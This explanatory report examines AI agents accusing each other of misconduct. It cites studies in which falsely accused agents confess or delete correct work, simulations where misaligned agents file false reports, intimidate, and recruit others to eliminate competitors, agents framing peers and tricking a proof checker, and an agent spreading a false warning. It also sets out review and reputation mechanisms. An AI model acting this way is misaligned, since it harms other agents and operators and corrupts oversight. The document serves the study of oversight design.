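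The researchers ran 14 models in Claude Code. Another model read each run and judged whether the agent had accepted at least part of the blame. It agreed with human experts in 85.0% of the runs the experts checked. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events, such as 60 attempts to connect to the website, and counted how many failed. The table shows seven of the models.

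| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

These rates limit what a confession can prove. Let g be the share of violators that confess and f the share of innocent agents that do. If the probability of a violation was p before the operator asked, then after a confession it is

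pg / (pg + (1 − p)f)

Suppose p = 10% and every violator confesses, so g = 1. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whose f is 41.0%, a confession raises the probability of guilt to only 21%. The figure is 14% for Qwen 3.5 9B and 76% for Claude Sonnet 5. Real violators surely confess less often. If only 30% confessed, a confession by GPT-5.6 Sol would lower the probability to 7.5%, because innocent agents would confess more often than guilty ones.

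These figures give only a rough estimate of f. Mao and colleagues made sure that the agent could not check the accusation, and an agent that can open its own logs may defend itself better. They also accused agents of faulty work, which is a milder charge than breaking a rule. They did not test agents that really were at fault, so g is unknown.

The accused agent's answer can still help the reviewer find evidence. In the backup story, the agent might reply that an engineer approved the copy and give the ticket number. The reply proves nothing by itself, but the reviewer can open the ticket in a minute. An answer with nothing to check should hardly change p.

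### How a false accusation can cause damage

The right-hand column of the table matters even to an operator that ignores confessions, because agents in the same experiment often responded to a false accusation by "repairing" work that had nothing wrong with it. In the billing example, the accused agent might hear that its copy of the customer table is a leak and delete the folder. If that copy was the approved backup, the company no longer has it to fall back on if the move goes wrong.

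Models that rarely confessed still did damage. Claude Opus 5 accepted blame in 8.7% of runs but did damage in 19.7%. In more than half of its damaging runs, it first cited the evidence that supported the work and then changed the work anyway. Weaker models mostly confessed and then made the change. An operator who reads only the agent's reply would miss much of the damage.

How the accusation reached the agent made a difference. When it was in the project's background files, agents accepted it and made the harmful change in 39.7% of runs. A reporter that writes its complaint into a shared project file may therefore do more harm than one that sends it privately to the operator. Accusations from someone in authority also led to more harm than neutral ones. Results varied by coding tool as well, with Grok 4.5 doing damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode.

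Halting first has a modest advantage, because a halted agent can't wreck its own work in response to a report. Under the review-first rule, the operator can get much of the same protection by keeping the report from the accused agent until the reviewer has decided. If the reviewer needs the agent's account, a neutral question such as "Where did you copy the customer table, and who approved it?" is probably safer than an accusation, though the experiment did not test such questions.

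Mao and colleagues also tested three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3 in four harnesses. Without safeguards, the models did damage in 41.9% of runs. A written rule that the agent must find new, checkable evidence before it deletes or reverses verified work reduced this to 13.2%. Blocking destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence, or a user confirmed a second time, reduced it to 11.9%. A block that switched on only when the recent conversation looked like a false confession or showed the agent ignoring evidence reduced it to 10.8%. All the accusations were false, so the test didn't measure how often the safeguards would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

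### Mistakes by the reviewer

A careful human can judge fault quite reliably when the question is narrow. *Verifying the Verifiers* studied coding agents that fail a benchmark task, where the fault may lie with the agent or with the task itself. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. Human annotators reached 0.929. The best AI reviewer, which could run code and tests in an isolated environment, reached 0.833 agreement with the humans. Weaker models too often blamed the task for the agent's failure, so as reviewers they might clear agents that had broken the rules.

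Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is more informative here than the percentage of correct decisions. Two people who checked the tasks for Mao and colleagues agreed on 93.2% of their decisions, but kappa was only 0.64 because most tasks got the same verdict, which made chance agreement likely. Peer reports could have the same problem. If one report in ten is true, a reviewer who rejects every report is right 90% of the time but misses every true report.

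The operator needs to know how often the reviewer confirms false reports and how often it rejects true ones. Suppose the reviewer judges 90% of each kind correctly and receives 100 reports, 10 of them true. It confirms 9 true reports and 9 false ones, so half of the agents it finds guilty are innocent. That is tolerable if the agents are only halted briefly, but not if they are removed.

An AI reviewer may also share the weaknesses of the agents it judges. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues simulated a children's rehabilitation clinic in which the fault sometimes lay with a parent who pressed for too many sessions. Out of 50 such simulations, teams of agents blamed the parent in none when they ran on GPT-OSS 20B, 5 on GPT-OSS 120B and 31 on DeepSeek. The GPT-OSS teams could not correct the mistake by voting because nearly all the voters made it. Reading the log as an outsider also helped. In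 the three scenarios that account for the difference, GPT-OSS 120B found the exact fault in 28 of 30 sessions as a single outside reviewer and in 2 of 30 as a voting team. The worst choice of reviewer is therefore probably a copy of the reporter's model that sees only what the reporter saw. The experiment didn't test an outside reviewer running on a different model from the team's, so it can't show how much that would help.

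Reviewers that read the whole log tend to blame whatever stands out. In the trading firm, the single model blamed the Fundamentals Analyst in 36 to 68 of the 85 sessions where another component was at fault, depending on which model was used. In the clinic, it almost never traced a fault to the doctor who opened the case, usually blaming someone who acted later or finding no fault at all. The accused agent in the billing example faces the same risk, because its script looks alarming and the approval is in a ticket that nobody has opened.

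The reporter's account could make this worse. The trading agents became far less accurate after reading their colleagues' suspicions, and a reviewer who starts with the reporter's conclusion is in a similar position. Those agents were voting, so the effect on a reviewer who decides alone may be smaller or larger. A simple precaution is to give the reviewer the script, the folder and the approval records first, ask whether the copy broke the rule, and only then show it the accusation.

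Many operators will let software recommend a decision and ask a human to approve it. The high agreement among human annotators doesn't carry over to this arrangement, because they were classifying failures for a study rather than working through a queue of urgent cases. Suppose the software misjudges 20 of every 100 reports, and the human checks a random quarter of its recommendations and approves the rest unread. Even if the human catches every mistake in the cases they check, about 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations will be approved. An operator can't tell from a high approval rate whether the human is checking the reports, but it can add reports with known answers to the queue and count how many wrong recommendations the human approves.

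## What happened when simulated agents could have each other removed?

Agents in the experiments on finding fault gained nothing by accusing one another, but in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, agents competed for rewards and could get rivals removed by reporting them. In two of the three simulations, agents trained on harmful material filed mostly false reports, and acting on every report removed innocent agents almost as fast as violators. Checking reports first helped, as did tracking how often each reporter had been right. Removal was always permanent and a review took no time, so the results show how far an operator can trust peer reports, but they don't show whether halting first does less harm than waiting.

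### Three simulated competitions

In the marketing simulation, each agent advertises a product with a post of up to 200 words per round. Language models play 64 users, who read all the posts and each pick a favourite or none. An agent's reward is the number of users who picked its post, so it gains when a popular competitor disappears.

The chatbot simulation pairs agents at random and gives both the same user request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer, the winner earns a point, and a leaderboard shows the agents with the best records.

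In the fishing simulation, agents share a lake of 3,000 fish, and each can catch up to 100 per round. The remaining fish reproduce, adding at most 225 fish a round. Twenty agents could therefore take about 11 fish each indefinitely, but each earns more in the short run by taking 100. If fewer than 100 fish remain, the fishery collapses and no agent can earn anything after that.

The researchers adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for fisheries. Some are broad. For example, the chatbots must give correct information, so an honest agent can break this rule by getting a fact wrong.

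A simulation lasts up to 15 rounds. In each round, an agent does its task and can report any number of others, once each, with a written reason. The instructions describe reporting as every agent's responsibility and warn that a report may get the other agent banned. All agents can see who has been banned but not who reported them. The researchers ran the main comparison eight times in each setting, each time with a different random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's chance events).

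### How the researchers made bad agents

Half of the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers made bad agents in two ways. One was to finetune Qwen3-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, which means training it further on selected examples. The examples contained bad advice and insecure code, and had nothing to do with reports or competitors. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment.

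The other way was to give a version of the same model one of three prompts. The aggressive prompt told the agent to win at all costs and ignore ethical constraints, but did not mention reports. The "subtle abuse" prompt openly added that the enforcement system could help eliminate competitors. The "explicit abuse" prompt told the agent to get rivals removed by reporting them with clever justifications. In these runs, the good agents were prompted to cooperate and report violations.

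The finetuned agents are the best evidence of what might happen by accident, because nobody told them to win at any cost. The two abuse prompts test how well an enforcement system withstands a deliberate attack, but they don't measure how often agents would attack it without being told to.

### Who filed false reports

The finetuned bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones in marketing and chatbots, while good agents rarely filed false reports. The researchers had a language model read the reasoning of 896 marketing agents. Bad agents linked their reports to beating competitors far more often than good agents did. One reported an agent with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Agents don't have to write down their motives, so the true share of reports meant to beat competitors may be higher.

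Some bad agents also used private messages to intimidate competitors or to ask other agents to report a third agent. In the fishing simulation, some threatened to report a competitor as leverage. If agents can recruit one another this way, an operator has to plan for dishonest or coordinated reports as well as single honest ones.

The chatbot evidence is weaker than the marketing evidence. In early trials, chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting and missed obvious violations, so the researchers told all of them to consider how to improve their place on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had done anything they should report. Giving these instructions together may have encouraged some agents to connect the two.

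In fishing, the finetuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. One likely reason is that every agent can see exactly how many fish the others caught, while judging whether an advertisement is deceptive takes more work. Selfish agents also gain most from removing whichever agent catches the most fish, and that agent is probably breaking the rules. A larger share of violators in fishing does not seem to explain the difference from chatbots, because the judge that labelled violations found them in about 55% of sampled agents in both.

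The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and found the same pattern in all three simulations. False reports did not become more common when the researchers added agents or showed marketing agents more of their competitors' posts. They suggest that agents may abuse reports whenever it helps them, or that current models can't adjust their strategy to the strength of the competition. But when the researchers doubled the number of finetuning examples from 10,000 to 20,000, bad agents filed more false reports and good agents filed more accurate ones.

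Agents in a different setting have also reported real misconduct. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical problems, in which some agents filed complaints after others had tricked the proof checker. They complained through a feedback system for bugs and concerns, where an agent probably had less to gain by lying than it would with a tool for removing rivals.

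Agents may punish the wrong targets even without a competitor to eliminate. In the games in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents chose how much to contribute and could punish one another. Those that contributed more received more punishment, and the option to punish did not increase cooperation, though it does among people. Software converted the agents' written decisions into numbers, which may have introduced some errors. Still, an operator should not assume a report is honest just because the reporter had nothing to gain from it.

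### Removing every reported agent

The simplest mechanism, called Naive, removes every reported agent without review. In the marketing and chatbot simulations with finetuned bad agents, it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

Ye and Steinhardt compare mechanisms with a score called normalized AUC (area under the curve). After each round, they plot the share of violators removed so far against the share of innocent agents removed. If a mechanism picks agents at random, the two shares grow together and the plot is a diagonal line. The score is the area under the mechanism's curve divided by the area under the diagonal up to the same share of innocent agents.

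Suppose a mechanism always removes violators at twice the rate of innocent agents, and ends up removing 80% of violators and 40% of innocent agents. The area under its curve is half of 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.16. The area under the diagonal is half of 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.08, so the score is 2. A random mechanism scores 1, and a lower score is worse than random.

The score measures how well a mechanism chooses whom to remove, not how many innocent agents it removes. If the same mechanism had removed only 20% of violators and 10% of innocent agents, its score would still be 2. But a very high score does limit that number, since a single run can score 6 only if it removes at most a third of the innocent agents.

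For this score, a violator is any agent that the judge, GPT-5 mini, found breaking a rule in at least one round. So a bad agent that a mechanism removed before it broke a rule counts as innocent.

With finetuned bad agents, Naive scored 1.33 in marketing and 1.10 in chatbots, only slightly better than random. In fishing, where most reports were accurate, it scored 3.14. With the aggressive prompt, Naive removed bad agents faster in marketing and chatbots but still removed many good ones. In fishing it scored 0.81, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds because agents filed false reports against almost everyone and most of the population was gone before the state of the lake could matter. These removals resemble a report cascade, but they don't require any agent to react to an earlier report, since bad agents can start by accusing everyone.

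### Checking reports and punishing reporters

Under the Checked mechanism, a language model called Qwen3-0.6B reviews each report before any agent is removed. It is less than a hundredth the size of the agents it judges. It reads the rules, the reporter's reason and what the accused agent did in the last three rounds, then gives a score of 1 for a clear violation, 0.5 if it is uncertain and 0 if it finds no violation. The mechanism removes the accused agent only if the score is 1.

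The researchers chose such a small model because a large one would cost too much at scale. An operator that receives a few reports a day could afford a much better reviewer, given how little Guo and colleagues' log analysis cost. Checked may therefore understate what reviewing reports can achieve. However, even a better model can't find an approval recorded elsewhere if it sees only the accused agent's actions.

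Checked scored higher than Naive in 11 of the 12 settings. Both scored 0.92 in the other, fishing with the explicit abuse prompt. The paper reports that Checked won all 12, so any difference in that setting must be too small to show at two decimal places.

Under Checked, an agent loses nothing when the reviewer rejects its report, and it can file another one in the next round. The reviewer has to check every report, so an agent that files many can drive up the operator's costs. Each false report also has a chance of getting past the reviewer.

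The Backfire mechanism removes the reporter if the reviewer rejects its report. This works well when bad agents lie all the time, because Backfire removes a bad agent each time the reviewer catches a lie. With the explicit abuse prompt, Backfire scored 6.83 in chatbots, compared with 1.36 for Checked.

But Backfire treats an honest mistake like a lie. With finetuned bad agents in chatbots, it scored 0.72, the worst result of any mechanism in any setting. If the backup story is true, Backfire would remove the agent that reported the export script, even though that agent had good reason to be suspicious. It would also remove an honest reporter if the reviewer made a mistake. An agent that understood this might not report anything.

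### Keeping a record of each reporter

The RepVote mechanism gives each agent a reputation based on its past reports. If the reviewer has confirmed v of them and rejected f, the reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, as if it had already made three reports and two were correct. This keeps one early mistake from reducing its reputation to zero. It is a standard way to estimate reliability from a small number of cases. *MiniRep* (2026), which studies reputation among debating agents, traces this kind of score to work by Jøsang and Ismail in 2002.

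When an agent reports another, RepVote adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused agent. The reviewer checks the accused agent when this score reaches 0.67, so a single report from a new agent is enough for a check, but one from an agent with a worse record is not. After the check, RepVote updates the reputation of everyone who contributed and resets the suspicion score to zero.

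An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones. It needs only two accurate reports to get back to 0.67 after each false one. In a system with many obvious violations, two accurate reports may take little effort.

EscRepVote, short for escalating RepVote, makes each false report cost more than the one before. The reputation becomes

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

where k sets the size of the penalty. The researchers used k = 3. After one false report and no accurate ones, an agent's reputation is 2/(3 + 3), or 0.33. After two, it is 2/(3 + 3 + 6), or 0.17.

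| False reports | RepVote reputation | Accurate reports needed to return to 0.67 | EscRepVote reputation | Accurate reports needed to return to 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

After an agent has filed one false report, each new report it makes adds only 0.33 to the accused agent's suspicion score. EscRepVote then needs two such reports to trigger a check, which together add about 0.67. They can come from two agents that have each filed one false report, but they could also come from one of them in different rounds, since the score carries over. When each report adds only 0.17, it takes four. An agent that keeps lying can still get others checked, but it needs more reports to do so.

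The difference grows with the number of reports. An agent that files 300 reports without ever letting its reputation fall below 0.67 can include at most 100 false ones under RepVote and 9 under EscRepVote. If every false report lowered its reputation by the same three points, the limit would be 42.

The same severity can hurt an honest agent. Suppose the reviewer rejects one in ten of an agent's reports, because the agent sometimes lacks information or the reviewer makes mistakes. Under EscRepVote, the agent's reputation is 0.67 after 20 reports, 0.51 after 50 and 0.36 after 100. Under RepVote, it would be 0.89 after 100 reports. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, the reputation of any agent with a constant share of false reports approaches zero, however small the share.

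This may not have mattered much in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a company could run its agents for months. The operator could let old mistakes expire, or ignore a low rate of rejected reports. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, use the second idea for online sellers run by language models. Their platform can't check whether a product listing is true and sees only unreliable complaints, so it ignores complaints up to a certain level. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) suggests a separate process for agents that fail because of software faults. The operator would give these agents' votes less weight and put their work at the end of the review queue, but wouldn't count the failures toward heavier penalties. The agents could return to full participation after a repair.

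Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms probably worked mainly by ignoring bad reporters rather than discouraging them. The agents did not find out whether the reviewer had rejected their reports, so they had little chance to learn that lying hurt their reputation. Yang and colleagues found that their sellers invented product features when there was no penalty but held back when they lost sales by doing so. Telling agents how false reports affect their standing might therefore prevent some false reports, but it would also show a clever agent how many lies it could tell before its standing suffered too much.

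A reputation also has to stay with the agent that earned it. In the simulations, each agent kept the same ID number throughout. If a company started a new copy of a model for each task, every copy would start with a reputation of 0.67, and a false reporter's record would disappear with the old copy. The operator could avoid this by attaching the record to whoever runs the agent, or to the model and its instructions.

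### Which mechanism worked best

The table gives the normalized AUC for all twelve settings, averaged over eight runs. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Simulation and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | **2.76** |
| Marketing, aggressive prompt | 1.97 | **3.38** | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
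| Marketing, subtle abuse prompt | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | **2.43** |
| Marketing, explicit abuse prompt | 0.91 | 1.34 | **3.00** | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | **2.39** |
| Chatbots, aggressive prompt | 2.18 | **5.07** | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, subtle abuse prompt | 1.05 | 2.15 | **5.80** | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, explicit abuse prompt | 0.74 | 1.36 | **6.83** | 1.62 | 1.83 |
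| Fishing, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | **7.65** | 4.47 |
| Fishing, aggressive prompt | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | **1.91** |
| Fishing, subtle abuse prompt | 0.97 | 1.15 | **2.00** | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, explicit abuse prompt | 0.92 | 0.92 | **2.45** | 1.56 | 2.23 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, and its lowest score was 1.77. Backfire came first in five settings, all with one of the abuse prompts, but it did worse than Naive in two others. An operator that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it has would therefore do better with EscRepVote, though Backfire might be better during a heavy attack of false reports.

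Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. In a separate test with four runs per setting, EscRepVote with the same k = 3 scored 3.40 in marketing with finetuned agents, compared with 2.76 in the main test, and 3.13 in chatbots with the aggressive prompt, compared with 3.93. The gap between 3.38 and 3.25 in the second row of the table therefore means little. Checked's advantage over Naive is more convincing because it appears in almost every row.

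The same test compared k = 1, 3, 5 and 7. Setting k to 3 worked best in six of nine settings, and setting it to 1 was never best. The best values in the other three settings followed no clear pattern, and the researchers attributed them to chance. For an operator, 3 is a reasonable starting point, but it should test other values on its own reports.

The reviewer used less computing under EscRepVote, which uses reputation, than under Checked in eight of the 12 settings. Across all 12, the difference ranged from 37% less to 71% more. EscRepVote skips some reports from agents with bad records, but it may also keep more agents in the simulation, and those agents can file more reports.

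### How reliable the scores are

All these scores depend on GPT-5 mini's judgement of which agents broke a rule. To check those judgements, the researchers gave transcripts to a stronger system based on GPT-5.4, with detailed instructions for each simulation. The two systems agreed on 88.8% of agents in the marketing simulation, 80.8% in the chatbot simulation and 81.5% in the fishing simulation.

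Most of the disagreements were violations that only the stronger judge found. GPT-5 mini missed 20 to 24% of the agents that the stronger judge considered violators. If the stronger judge is right, 13% of the agents scored as innocent in marketing, 28% in chatbots and 37% in fishing had broken a rule. Some removals scored as mistakes may therefore have been justified, and Naive may have been somewhat less unfair than it scored. However, the stronger judge is also a language model, and there are no human labels to check either judge against.

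GPT-5 mini read the agents' private reasoning as well as their actions, because the researchers wanted its labels to reflect intent. The reviewer saw only the actions, as a real platform usually would. Some of the violations GPT-5 mini found could not have been detected from the actions alone.

The reviewer reads the reporter's reason, so a more capable liar could also mislead the reviewer with a persuasive one. Ye and Steinhardt did not test this. Agents might also fabricate evidence. *When AI Agents Clash* describes an Anthropic study in which agents with conflicting instructions wrote scripts designed to frame other agents for system errors. Asking more agents wouldn't necessarily help. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports a claim by the startup Emergence that its simulated agents believed false information from one another without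 checking it and voted to "kill" one of the agents.

### What changes when a halt is reversible

An innocent agent that Naive removes in round 3 misses the remaining 12 rounds. If the agent were instead halted while the report was reviewed for one round, it would miss only that round. False reports would then do much less harm on average, and an operator could accept many more of them.

In the simulations, any agent could report the same target again in the next round. If every report triggered a one-round halt, a rival could keep an innocent agent out of work for as long as it kept reporting it, even if the reviewer rejected every report. A record of past reports would therefore still be useful under a halt-first rule, because the operator could stop halting agents when the accuser had already been wrong. Ye and Steinhardt used reputation only to decide which reports to check, so nobody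 has shown how well this would work.

Checked resembles a review-first rule, but its reviews take no time. The software collected everyone's actions, processed all the reports and then started the next round, so an accused agent never got an extra turn during a review. The experiment therefore left out the main drawback of reviewing first. If each review had taken three rounds, Checked would have looked worse compared with Naive, although the score would not have measured how much harm the violators did in those rounds.

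EscRepVote can also cause a delay. If only one agent notices a violation and its reputation is 0.33, the reviewer doesn't look at the case until another agent reports it or the same agent reports it again. The violator keeps working until then. In the billing example, an agent that had once raised a false alarm might be the only one to see the export script. An operator could reduce this risk by checking every report that alleges serious harm, whatever the reporter's record.

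The experiment also compared only removal and no action. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes milder steps, such as keeping a suspected agent out of valuable transactions or removing it for a fixed period, with longer exclusions for repeated or better-proven violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest testing temporary suspensions and limits on how often an agent can act. They expect these measures to harm innocent agents less but also to discourage violations less.

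The wording of the rules may affect how readily agents support removing one another. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents in another fishing simulation voted on proposals to remove a member. When the researchers told them that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, support for removal fell by 28 percentage points. The proposal met none of these conditions, so support should ideally have fallen to zero. A note about duty to the community changed support by only 6 points. Voting is different from filing a report, but an operator could easily test a report form that asks for the rule broken, the evidence and any earlier warning.

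## Can false and retaliatory reports halt a whole population?

False and retaliatory reports could halt most of a population if the operator halts every accused agent and each halt provokes, on average, more than one further halt. Reviewing reports first makes this much less likely, because each rejected false report ends a chain of halts. There is little evidence on how often AI agents would start such a chain, since the mass removals in Ye and Steinhardt's fishing simulation may not have been a chain reaction.

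### How one report leads to another

Suppose the operator halts the billing agent because the test-repair agent reported it. A third agent that needs the billing agent's work may then retaliate by reporting the test-repair agent, either to punish it or to discredit its accusation. The billing agent could do the same once it is running again.

An agent with no stake in the dispute may still notice that a single report can stop an agent. If it expects someone to report it eventually, it may report its most likely accuser first. This fear can set off a cascade of reports even if nobody has broken a rule.

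Other agents may read the complaint in the team chat and file it again as their own, even if they aren't hostile or afraid. If they all copy a complaint about the billing agent, only the billing agent stops. Copying halts more agents only when the accusation widens, for example to every agent that has used the same storage folder.

### Reporting first out of fear

A simple game shows when fear of being reported is enough to make innocent agents report each other. Two innocent agents work under a halt-first rule. An agent that keeps working gets 1, while a halted agent gets 0 and cannot report. Deciding to report reduces an agent's payoff by f, the effort of preparing the report, even if the other agent reports first. If both decide to report, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives one agent's average payoff.

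| | The other agent stays quiet | The other agent reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay quiet** | 1 | 0 |
| **Report** | 1 − f | 1/2 − f |

An agent does better by staying quiet if the other agent stays quiet and reporting has any downside for the reporter, and it does better by reporting if the other agent reports and f is below 0.5. For any f between 0 and 0.5, "nobody reports" and "everybody reports" are therefore both stable, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. Both agents are much better off when nobody reports.

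Which of the two happens depends on how likely each agent thinks the other is to report. Call that probability q. An agent's average payoff is 1 − f − q/2 if it reports and 1 − q if it stays quiet, so reporting is better when q > 2f. If f is 0.05, reporting is better for an agent once it thinks the chance that the other will report is above 10%. A few false reports could convince agents that the chance is that high.

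The game leaves out anything an agent gains when a rival is halted. If that gain is larger than f, an agent does better by reporting even a rival that would never report it, and "nobody reports" is no longer stable.

An accurate review before the halt removes the fear, because a false report then stops nobody and an innocent agent gains nothing by reporting first. If the review comes after the halt, some of the motive to report first remains. Let t be the share of its working time that an innocent agent loses before the reviewer clears it. Against an agent that reports, it loses t if it stays quiet and f plus an average of t/2 if it reports. It therefore loses less by reporting when f is below t/2. For a one-hour review during a 20-hour job, t is 5%, so the limit for f is 2.5%.

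The operator could also halt an agent for the same length of time when the reviewer rejects its report. A frightened agent would then lose t whether its report came first or second, and would gain nothing by filing it. But the operator would also punish honest mistakes, as Ye and Steinhardt's Backfire mechanism did.

A real violator has another reason to report first. If the billing agent is stealing data and notices that the test-repair agent has opened its script, it can file a false report and, under a halt-first rule, have the test-repair agent halted before that agent can report the theft. An accurate reviewer will clear the test-repair agent later, but the theft may be complete by then.

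The operator could let halted agents keep filing reports. An agent would then gain no protection by reporting first, because the agent it accused could still report it. However, a halted agent could also file reports in revenge. It would probably be safest for the operator to accept reports from halted agents but wait for a reviewer to read them before halting anyone else.

Under a review-first rule, the accused agent can retaliate during the review by reporting the reporter, asking other agents to do so, or damaging the reporter's files. A counter-report that also has to wait for a reviewer does little harm beyond lengthening the queue. If an operator ignored all reports from accused agents, a violator could disqualify every likely witness by accusing it first. Reviewing the report and counter-report as one case avoids this problem.

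### When a cascade keeps growing

Let r be the average number of further halts that one halt provokes. If r is below 1, the first halt leads to r more, those lead to r², and so on. The total, including the first halt, is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

This is 2 when r = 0.5, 10 when r = 0.9 and 100 when r = 0.99. The cascade dies out in each case, but when r is near 1, a small increase in it adds many halts.

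Above 1, a large cascade becomes possible, and it may stop only when too few working agents are left. Suppose the population is large and well mixed, so that every agent is equally likely to report any other. The share z that a large cascade eventually halts is then the solution of

z = 1 − e^(−rz)

Epidemiologists use the same equation for the final size of an epidemic. The share halted is about 18% at r = 1.1, 58% at r = 1.5 and 80% at r = 2. Even when r is above 1, a cascade may die out early by chance. At r = 1.5, about 42% of cascades do so if the number of further halts that each halt causes follows a Poisson distribution.

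The equation assumes that the operator halts each agent at most once. If cleared agents return and others can report them again, the cascade may continue indefinitely. At r = 1.5, it would settle with about a third of the agents halted at any one time, because each halt provokes one more when two thirds of the agents are still working.

Real agents mostly know the ones they work with, so a cascade might stay within one team. But an agent that works with every team, such as one that checks all new code, could spread it to other teams.

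The operator can lower r by preventing reports or by acting on fewer of them. Suppose each halt provokes 1.5 false reports. If all of them lead to halts, r is 1.5. If a reviewer reads them first and wrongly confirms one in ten, r is 0.15, and one initial halt leads to about 1.2 halts in total, including itself. Review works only while the reviewer remains accurate, and a cascade produces the kind of backlog that overloads reviewers.

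### Retaliation by people and by language models

Economists have measured retaliation in a game about a shared fund. In *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004), each member of a group of four received 20 units a round and decided how much to invest in the fund. Every unit invested returned 0.4 units to each member, so the group earned most when everyone invested everything, but each person earned most by investing nothing. Members then saw one another's investments and could pay to reduce someone's income. Anyone punished could then pay to reduce the punisher's income.

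In groups that changed every round, people retaliated after 25% of the 136 punishments. About 55% of these responses were as severe as the original punishment, and 13% were more severe. The published article, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), also reports retaliation for about a quarter of punishments. People became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than those that could not punish. Nikiforakis attributed the retaliation partly to strategy and partly to a desire for revenge.

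If halts provoked retaliation at the same rate and every act of retaliation led to a halt, r would be 0.25. One halt would then result in about 1.3 halts in total, including the first, which is far from a runaway cascade. But each round of the game ended after one chance to retaliate, so the experiment could not show a long feud within a round. Only the person who had been punished could retaliate, while an AI agent may have allies that could do so too. Retaliating also cost people money, while an agent may be able to file a report with almost no effort.

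The size of the effect on cooperation is less certain. The 2004 paper reports that the option to punish and hit back raised average investment by 5%, compared with 51% in a control session where nobody could hit back. But the session averages in the same table imply a rise of about 40%. The gap is clearer in the last round, when people invested an average of 3.08 units if others could hit back and 9.25 in the control session.

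People also take revenge on outsiders, whose position is closer to that of an agent reporting misconduct that did not affect it. *Third-party punishment and counter-punishment in one-shot interactions* (2014) describes a three-person game in which many people retaliated against a third party who had punished them. The threat of retaliation made third parties much less willing to punish, but selfish behaviour did not become more common.

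Retaliation doesn't always undermine cooperation. In *Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners*, Andrighetto and colleagues studied groups whose members stayed together and kept the same identification numbers, so everyone could trace who had done what. Nikiforakis's participants, they note, had no fixed identifiers. They did not find less cooperation than in earlier experiments without counter-punishment. Groups that could communicate contributed and earned more, whether or not members could retaliate. An operator can also give its agents lasting identities, but communication may help agents less than it helped these groups, since some of Ye and Steinhardt's agents used private messages to recruit others against a rival.

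The language models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* showed almost no retaliation in a similar game. Across six sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the sizes that tended to punish generous members already did so in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

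This is only weak reassurance, because the agents never learned who had punished them and so could not retaliate against the right one. They could if the operator named the reporter. Keeping the name from other agents should make retaliation harder, though the billing agent might still guess who reported it if only one other agent had opened its script.

Small changes to an experiment can also greatly change its result. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran twelve open models through several social games, including a shared fund with punishment. Swapping the order in which two actions were listed reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. An operator should therefore estimate r with its own agents, for example by halting a few of them in a test environment and counting the reports that follow.

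### When agents repeat an accusation

For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six AI agents email accounts, file storage and access to chat servers. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. In the cases where agents interacted, no agent falsely accused another, but in some of them agents spread or acted on accusations without properly checking them.

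In one case, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash, falsely told it that a named person was planning violence, and asked it to spread the warning as widely as possible. Ash emailed its entire mailing list and tried to post the warning on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a temporary suspension blocked it. However, this accusation came from a human and concerned a person rather than an agent.

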